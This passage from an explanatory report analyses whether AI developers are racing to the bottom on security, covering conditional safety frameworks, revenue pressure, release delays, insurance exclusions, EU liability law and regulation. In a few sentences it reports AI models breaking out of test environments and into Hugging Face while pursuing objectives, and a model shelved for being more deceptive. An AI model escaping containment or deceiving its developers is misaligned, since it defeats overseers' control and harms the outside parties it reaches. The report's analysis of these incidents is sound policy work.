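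| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival confirmed to have released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May reduce its requirements, publicly, but must stay above the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | May not adopt the measures itself |

OpenAI's conditions are the tightest of those that allow a reduction in safeguards. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would work if only one company used such a rule, but it is less reliable if two do. Suppose the company with weaker safeguards releases a dangerous model, and its competitor lowers its own safeguards to just above that level. The first company may then feel that it has room to lower its safeguards too, and the rule doesn't stop the two from continuing down in small steps. OpenAI's condition about overall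 risk should catch this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Google DeepMind's wording gives the company the most discretion, because it sets no standard of proof and requires no announcement. A company also doesn't have to explain removing a measure it never adopted. Google DeepMind may equally be the most honest of the three about how such decisions are usually made.

### The money

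The sums at stake grew sharply during 2026. Fortune reported in November, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Revenue grew about 47% from the previous quarter, after growing about 144% the quarter before. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of which was a non-cash accounting charge. Its future spending commitments, mostly for computing, were about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

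The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Google DeepMind can draw on its parent company, Alphabet, which planned to spend up to $205 billion on data centres and other investments in 2026. But according to The Next Web, this spending had pushed even Alphabet's free cash flow below zero.

Commitments of this kind make delay more painful, because a developer must pay for the computing it has ordered whether or not it has a new model to sell. Anthropic earns about $1.3 billion a week, so if a new model would raise sales by 5%, holding it back for six weeks would cost roughly $390 million in revenue. Anthropic can afford that, since it has $131 billion in cash according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for its public share offering. A delay that permanently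 lost customers would be harder to afford.

None of this shows that a developer set a security standard for financial reasons. In its policy and its post about version 3.0, Anthropic gives its competitive position, not revenue, as the reason. It comes closest to admitting a financial motive when it says in the policy that the Roadmap's goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which it offers as a reason for publishing them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the five most striking warnings in the prospectus. They include catastrophe caused by Anthropic's own models, but none describes a security decision made for financial reasons.

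The two motives are hard to separate. A developer stays at the frontier by buying computing power with revenue and investors' money. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. A company would want to avoid falling behind whether it cared only about safety research or only about profit, and it might write the same policy in either case.

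Anthropic's legal form gives it some protection from shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance investors' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. The trust can elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who wanted faster releases could sell their shares, but they would find it difficult to make the company speed up. The founders could make it do so, and they believe that Anthropic has to stay at the front of AI development.

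### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders have long argued that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and describes three ways one careful company can counteract it: others adopt the safety techniques it publishes, its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry, and its good practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to adopt them too.

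He illustrates the last of these with an example from his own recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, because a few hundred researchers are worth a great deal to these companies and can choose where to work. But it works only for practices that researchers care about and can see, which includes a jailbreak defence described in a published paper but mostly excludes the controls around model weights. Researchers may even prefer an employer with fewer of these controls, because the controls slow them down.

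The best evidence for the theory is that others copied the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and 11 companies besides Anthropic had one by early 2026. Some also introduced classifiers against biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the frameworks for their own rules. The classifiers are stronger evidence because they provide protection that a company may only promise in a framework. Companies can also copy a weakness. Williams and Freund worry that they will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

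In 2026, developers also held back models they could have sold. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. In June, the research group Epoch AI examined whether the danger was overhyped. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them. The restriction cost Anthropic sales but also brought it publicity. It ended fairly soon, when Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

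OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it was permitted to do. These flaws also make an agent a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. Still, it gave up a planned release while its main competitors were selling strong models, and it didn't release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, until November.

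The clearest case came on November 30, when Anthropic announced a six-week delay for a frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that its classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring, and said it might extend the delay in January. Version 3.4 did not require it to wait for its competitors, or to wait at all. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, but this time it did, at least briefly.

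It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. It had released Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before, so it was still competing during the delay. In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, the size of a leader's lead limits how much safety it can add without falling behind, and six weeks may be about as long as Anthropic could wait. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that calls for legislation, and he said he hoped to encourage the rest of the industry. Competitors' responses will be a fairer test of the theory than the delay itself.

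### Resignations and a breach

Some people inside these companies don't believe standards are rising fast enough. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

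Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of the gap between what OpenAI tested and what it published, so his judgement deserves weight. But as reported, neither man named a security standard that his company had lowered because of a competitor. Racing could have broken the culture, but so could rapid growth or managers who were never much interested in security. People who resign in protest are also not a random sample of staff. Many who share their worries stay because, like Amodei, they think a careful company at the frontier is better than none.

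In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one of several cases that summer in which companies' models got out of their test environments while pursuing an objective. These cases show that the barriers were too weak, but they do not establish whether haste was the reason. The break-in suggests that the industry's security had not kept up with its models, even at the companies with the most detailed promises.

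### Whether this is a race to the bottom

Anthropic weakened its promises about future models when it withdrew its commitment to SL4 and the implied pause. It kept its existing protections and improved some of them. Its position looks worse relative to the danger, because Anthropic has determined that it has reached a threshold at which it thinks the whole industry needs SL4, yet it has not committed to having SL4 itself.

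The evidence on the second test, whether rivals were the cause, is unusually direct. All three companies say in writing that their protections may depend on what others do, and Anthropic says it rewrote its policy mainly because of how competitors behave. But outsiders shouldn't simply take Anthropic's word for it, because blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting that a promise was too expensive. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it lowered its promise because of what rivals might do, before any of them had forced it to. In a true race to the bottom, the other companies would now respond by lowering their own promises. That hasn't clearly happened, and in November 2026 OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

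The third test is whether the companies would prefer a higher standard if all of them kept it. Anthropic has gone further than most by publishing the standard it would prefer, and Amodei and Hassabis both said in January that they would support a pause if everyone else paused. Such statements are weak evidence until someone proposes a rule the companies could sign. Williams and Freund complained in March 2026 that Anthropic's efforts to get regulation fell short of its own reasoning, which implied that nothing else would solve the problem. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers them by proposing compulsory risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, and limits on the speed of development. He still rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, so there is also a limit to how high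 a standard he would accept.

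## What can hold a minimum standard in place: customers, insurers, liability and law

A developer can rewrite its own promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so a lasting minimum standard needs outsiders who can make weak security expensive. Customers can refuse to buy, insurers can raise premiums, victims can sue and regulators can impose fines. In the two-company game, any expected penalty above $1 million made both companies do the security work. But each outsider sees only part of a company's security and cares about only part of the losses.

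### What large customers can demand

In April 2025 Patrick Opet, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, wrote in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) that competition was driving the bank's software suppliers to rush out new features at the expense of robust security. He asked them to rank security "equal to or above launching new products". Several suppliers had suffered security incidents in the previous three years, and the bank had isolated some of them from its systems.

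Opet's letter is about software that companies rent over the internet, but one of his examples is an AI tool that organises calendars and connects directly to a company's email. An attacker who breaks into the tool can also reach confidential messages. The letter is evidence that a very large buyer blames competition for weak security, but it gives no figures, and any buyer would like more security at the same price.

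A customer of this size can put security terms in its contracts. It might insist on attacking the product with its own red team before buying, and on compensation if an agent leaks its data. Compensation moves part of the loss to the company that could have prevented it. Opet also wants continuous evidence that a supplier's controls work, because a supplier can pass a yearly check and be careless for the rest of the year.

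Other customers benefit if the supplier responds by fixing a model they all use, but not if it builds the bank a separate, better-protected version. Some of the remedies Opet lists, such as letting customers host the software themselves, would likewise protect only the customers who use them.

Customers' threat to buy elsewhere is weak because, as Opet concedes, companies have little choice but to rely on a few leading suppliers. He urges them to reject risky connections until something better exists, but a bank that does so alone may fall behind banks that don't, so buyers have a collective action problem of their own. The letter sets no deadline or penalty. A small business can't negotiate at all, and even JPMorganChase has little reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers from a jailbroken chatbot.

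### Published test results

Small customers could still choose well if they could compare how secure products are. Suppose the bank choosing between an agent for $100,000 a year and a more secure one for $130,000 would lose $1 million in a serious incident. If a reliable public test implied that the yearly chance of such an incident was 5% with the cheaper agent and 1% with the other, the more secure agent would be worth buying, because it would reduce the bank's expected losses by $40,000 a year for an extra $30,000.

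Some developers and government institutes already publish this kind of information. But developers can choose tests that make their models look good, as GPT-5.5's very different results on two benchmarks suggest. Government results can also come too late for early buyers, as they did with GLM-5.2.

Voluntary publication also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. A developer that reports that 1% of attacks on its model succeed can look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. A rule requiring all developers to put their models through the same test before release would remove that disadvantage. Keeping the test unpublished would prevent developers from training their models on the answers.

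Public tests are less useful for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of how a company guards them would help thieves. An auditor could instead publish just the RAND security level a company had reached, which would at least let regulators and competitors check its promises. Such checks matter for commitments like Anthropic's, which depend on good evidence about what rivals do.

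### Why insurers could help and why some are leaving

An insurer can afford experts to inspect a company's security, and it loses money if they are wrong. In the earlier spending example, a breach would cost the company $10 million. If the company spends $532,000 on security, the risk of a breach is 6.3%, and an insurer would need about $632,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If the company spends nothing, the risk is 40% and the insurer would need $4 million. A company quoted both prices would see what its security was worth.

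This works only if the insurer can tell the two companies apart. If it can't, and half its customers are careless, it has to charge everyone about $2.3 million. The careful companies then do better without insurance, which leaves the insurer with the careless ones. Insured companies also have less reason to spend on security, since the insurer pays for a breach. A premium covers only what the company would have to pay, so other people's losses affect the premium only if the law makes the company liable for them.

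Until recently, many general insurance policies covered AI accidents only because nothing in them excluded such accidents, which insurers call silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes coverage from a company's general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" caused by generative AI. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a company's products and completed work.

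The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, meant for policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes. It excludes claims over any use or development of AI, even a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material was made with AI.

Insurers have reasons for AI exclusions that have little to do with careless security. They have few past losses from which to calculate a premium, and no leading court case shows how judges will read the new wording. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination rather than hijacked agents. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, argues that without them an insurer might refuse to cover the customer at all.

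It is unclear how many insurers use the exclusions. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" them. But in July 2026, Lam didn't know how many had adopted them, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected some to hold back for fear of losing customers. Other companies are selling AI cover, including the start-up Armilla, working with Lloyd's, and the reinsurer Munich Re, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The law firm Fenwick says separate cyber policies may still pay for a data breach that involves an AI system.

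An insurance exclusion returns the loss to the company, which then has more reason to prevent it. But the company no longer has an insurer inspecting its security and offering a discount for improvements, and if it is small, it may be unable to compensate its victims.

### Liability for defective software

Liability addresses the externality directly by making the company pay. The EU revised its law on defective products in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, and counts the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

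A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several of the detailed rules bear on AI agents:

- A weakness that attackers can exploit may be a defect, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a criminal did the damage.
- A manufacturer that can still update a product may be liable if it fails to supply a necessary security update.
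- Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, and no contract can remove the manufacturer's liability to the victim.
- If a case is too complex for a victim to prove, the court can presume a defect that the victim shows to be likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

The third rule matters for companies that warn users about prompt injection and tell them they are responsible for what the agent does. In Europe, such a notice may not protect the company, although a court can reduce the damages if the user was also careless.

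The rules also affect the choice of a cheap model. Someone who publishes free software outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds that software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from the importer. A start-up that sells European consumers an assistant built on a free Chinese model could therefore have to pay for harm caused by the model's weaknesses.

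The directive leaves out many of the losses that AI security failures cause, because it compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What goes wrong | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A hijacked agent deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes, for example for the cost of recovering them |
| A hijacked agent wipes a company's customer records | No, because the data are professional |
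| A hijacked agent leaks a customer's address | No, though data protection law may help |
| A fraudster uses a jailbroken chatbot to cheat a pensioner out of savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | No, because the victim is a company |

In the spending example, a breach cost the company $10 million and other people $30 million. Suppose the directive covers $6 million of the outside losses. If every victim claims successfully, the company's loss rises to $16 million, its best spending on security rises from $532,000 to $700,000, and the remaining risk falls from 6.3% to 5%. If only half the claims succeed, it spends $621,000. Either way, spending stays well below the $1,165,000 that would be best for everyone.

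A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that defence looks hopeless for prompt injection, which developers have described in public. The harder question for courts is how much safety people are entitled to expect from an agent when attackers can hijack every agent on the market. Under the directive, a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. If courts judge products by the industry's ordinary practice, a race to the bottom could lower the legal standard along with the companies' own. Binding security rules would help prevent this. Courts have to take them into account, and they presume that a product is defective if it breaks a rule meant to prevent the damage in question.

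Some European politicians want to close the gaps. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, has called for a liability act that also covers testing and development. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a related idea that would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

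### Laws that demand a level and laws that demand a plan

Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and it does little about disasters too large for a company to pay for. Regulation can require protection beforehand. Some new laws require a certain level of security, though usually in vague terms, and others only require a company to publish a plan and follow it.

| Law | Whom it mainly covers | What it demands | When it applies |
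|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | An "adequate" level of security, and risk management | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of AI for uses such as hiring or medical devices | An appropriate level of security | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Security suited to the risk, and updates | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
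| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published plan that the company must follow | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A published plan that the company must follow | From January 2027 |

The EU has explained its demands on developers in a voluntary code of practice. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a developer can sign the code or find another way to comply with the AI Act. According to the security professionals' association ASIS International, the code's safety and security chapter requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for a model and the buildings and machines that hold it, throughout the model's life, to prevent theft and unauthorised access or release.

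Each signatory to the code sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, roughly the attackers RAND's SL3 is designed to stop. This requires more than publishing a plan, but it doesn't set a fixed security level, because the company still decides which measures are enough. The code's explicit minimum is also lower than the SL4 that Anthropic recommends for the industry.

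The code also covers how companies make decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the owners, and who checks that the system works. These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. In the example of the exception that a manager renewed in five minutes, such rules would give someone else the job of checking it, though that person might still agree with the manager.

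Enforcement has barely begun. In October 2026 the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their models' break-ins that summer. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, as summarised in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

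The cases will test how broadly the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests, so legal experts doubt that it covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the experts are right, a developer could comply with the Act by being careful with everything it sells, even if it is careless with more powerful models that only its staff can use.

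The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic sells $68 billion a year, which would put the limit at about $2 billion. The Act uses sales from the previous financial year, though, so the limit for a company growing this fast would be less than 3% of its current sales. In the earlier example, holding back a model for six weeks cost Anthropic roughly $390 million in revenue. If that delay would prevent a $2 billion fine, it would be worth accepting only if the chance of being fined without it was above 19%. This treats all the lost revenue as lost profit, so the true threshold would be lower. A regulator that has never fined anyone may struggle to convince companies that the chance is that high.

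California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, which must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. A developer that substantially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain why it made the changes. The law therefore lets the state enforce commitments that were previously voluntary, but it doesn't set how strict those commitments must be. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

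Enforceable promises are harder to break quietly, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. A company's lawyers may prefer "we will take appropriate measures" to "we will reach SL4 by June" because the state could act on the second. SB 53's fines go up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes, so bad publicity probably matters more than the fine. SB 53 and the EU code overlap somewhat, and METR (2025) drew on both when it set out the elements of a safety and security framework, so one document may meet most of the requirements of each.

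The Cyber Resilience Act is a general EU law on digital products, from baby monitors to computer programs. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to give a first warning about a flaw that attackers are already using and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). From December 11, 2027, they will also have to build security into their designs and fix flaws throughout a product's life. Some products that are especially important for security may need an outside assessment before they go on sale.

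One of the later requirements is that a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. Read literally, this would be a serious problem for a browser with a built-in agent, because prompt injection has no complete fix. Regulators may decide that a general weakness in language models isn't a vulnerability in this sense, or that limiting what the agent can do is enough. Models that customers reach only over the internet may fall outside the act. The act offers the clearest legal argument against routine exceptions, but nobody can rely on it until these questions are settled.

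### How a weak rule can lower security

A minimum standard can make security worse if it applies to the wrong company at the wrong level. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which models a developer and a deployer working on the same product. The developer makes its AI model safe up to some level, and the deployer can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. For each company, every additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

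Their simplest example can be put in dollars. Suppose a product with safety level x brings in x times $100 million, which the developer and deployer split equally, and adding an amount y of safety costs a company y² times $100 million. Without any rule, each company adds 0.25. The product then has a safety level of 0.5 and brings in $50 million, and each company makes $18.75 million after its costs.

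Now a regulator requires deployers to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly less than they were already reaching. The developer can stop working on safety, because the law will make the deployer do it. Reaching 0.49 alone costs the deployer $24 million of its $24.5 million share of the revenue, but the remaining half a million or so is still better than abandoning the product. The developer makes $24.5 million and spends nothing on safety. The product is less safe than before the rule, and the deployer has lost most of its profit.

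Without the rule, a developer that did nothing would receive $12.5 million, less than it makes by doing its share, because the deployer would add only 0.25. A weak rule removes this incentive for the developer to do its share. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak rule for deployers backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some of it.

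A minimum can't reduce safety if it is at or above the level companies would have reached anyway. Setting a minimum for each company also prevents a drop in safety, and it can make both better off. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, the product becomes twice as safe and each company makes $25 million. Neither would have gone that far alone, because each receives only half of the revenue its work brings in. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this is why some companies ask for regulation.

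The result depends on the model's assumptions, and Tsoy's model doesn't reproduce it. Nobody has shown it happening in the AI industry, but it is still a good reason not to put the whole burden on deployers. The EU currently puts more of the burden on developers, because its rules for developers of general-purpose models apply while it has postponed those for high-risk uses. In an illustration with one developer and three deployers, Laufer and colleagues found that a rule for the developer alone made all three products slightly safer.

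### A second race, between governments

Governments also compete for investment, jobs and military strength, and one that fears falling behind may loosen its rules. Brandeis described a similar race between American states.

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. When members of the European Parliament debated this in October, van Sparrentak urged the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the postponement, said that colleagues who wanted more regulation lived on "a completely different planet" (Stanciuc). Kokalari thinks the AI Act is already a complete set of rules, although parts of it have yet to take effect.

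The American government weighs AI regulation against competition with China. In November 2026, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

These statements are evidence of some of the conditions for a race to the bottom. The EU did lower or delay its standards and gave competitiveness as a reason. It is much less clear that governments would welcome a higher standard if everyone kept it. Trump's remark suggests that his government wouldn't, and the European centre-right objects to more rules in themselves as well as because of America. An international agreement would offer little to a government that thinks the rules are bad policy.

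The pull is also weaker than it was with Delaware, whose law a company could choose without giving up its customers in other states. EU rules on AI and defective products apply to whatever a company sells in Europe, so a developer that moves its headquarters from Paris to Texas still has to follow them unless it gives up its European customers. The liability directive also bars EU countries from setting stricter or looser rules of their own on the matters it covers. This prevents countries from undercutting each other, but it also stops a cautious country from setting a higher standard that others might copy.

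The EU has loosened some of its rules, but it kept the new liability rules for software, and the AI Office received its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, even though both states have a great deal of AI business to lose.

### The case against strict minimums

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same whatever the company's size. If it comes to $2 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in sales would spend a fifth of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic would spend a negligible share. Strict rules could therefore protect the largest developers from competition. In *Cyber Resilience Act*, Tsai (2026) quotes a software developer who calls the duties due in December 2027 "extremely heavy" and says that free security updates must continue for at least five years after each purchase. A small company whose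 product depends on an AI model could then have to defend an old version against attacks that were unknown when it was sold.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies or reduce their duties. SB 53 applies its main duties only to large developers, and the liability directive lets a manufacturer waive, by contract, its right to recover damages from a small software company whose product it uses. But a start-up's email assistant reads the same hostile messages as Microsoft's, and start-ups have been the quickest to adopt cheap models. Exempting small companies makes more sense for rules on protecting model weights, since few of them have weights that a foreign state would want to steal.

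Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. If a law had required Anthropic's first classifiers in early 2025, every developer would have had to use a design that needed a lot of computing power, about a year before a far more efficient one appeared. If a law required a particular benchmark score, models would soon learn to pass the test without becoming much more secure. Words such as "adequate" last longer, but companies decide what they mean until a regulator or court disagrees. As a compromise, the law could name the attackers a company must withstand, and an independent body could update the tests. The EU code already goes some way towards naming the attackers, but it lets each company judge whether it can withstand them.

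Companies may leave the market if a standard is expensive enough. Suppose the two companies in the dollar version of Laufer and colleagues' example must share the work equally. Their profits rise until the required level reaches 1, twice what they would choose without a rule. Above 1.5 they would be better off with no rule, and above 2 they would lose money and abandon the product. These numbers are optimistic because customers in the example pay for every improvement in safety, whereas real customers often can't see those improvements.

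So far, the evidence that developers would carry out a threat to leave looks weak. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the AI Office's questions, and neither has announced that it will leave Europe over the AI Act. Europe is too large a market to give up lightly, but a small state that set a strict standard alone would have less power over developers. If careful developers did leave, their customers could still download an open-weight model that no regulator can recall, and some would end up less secure.
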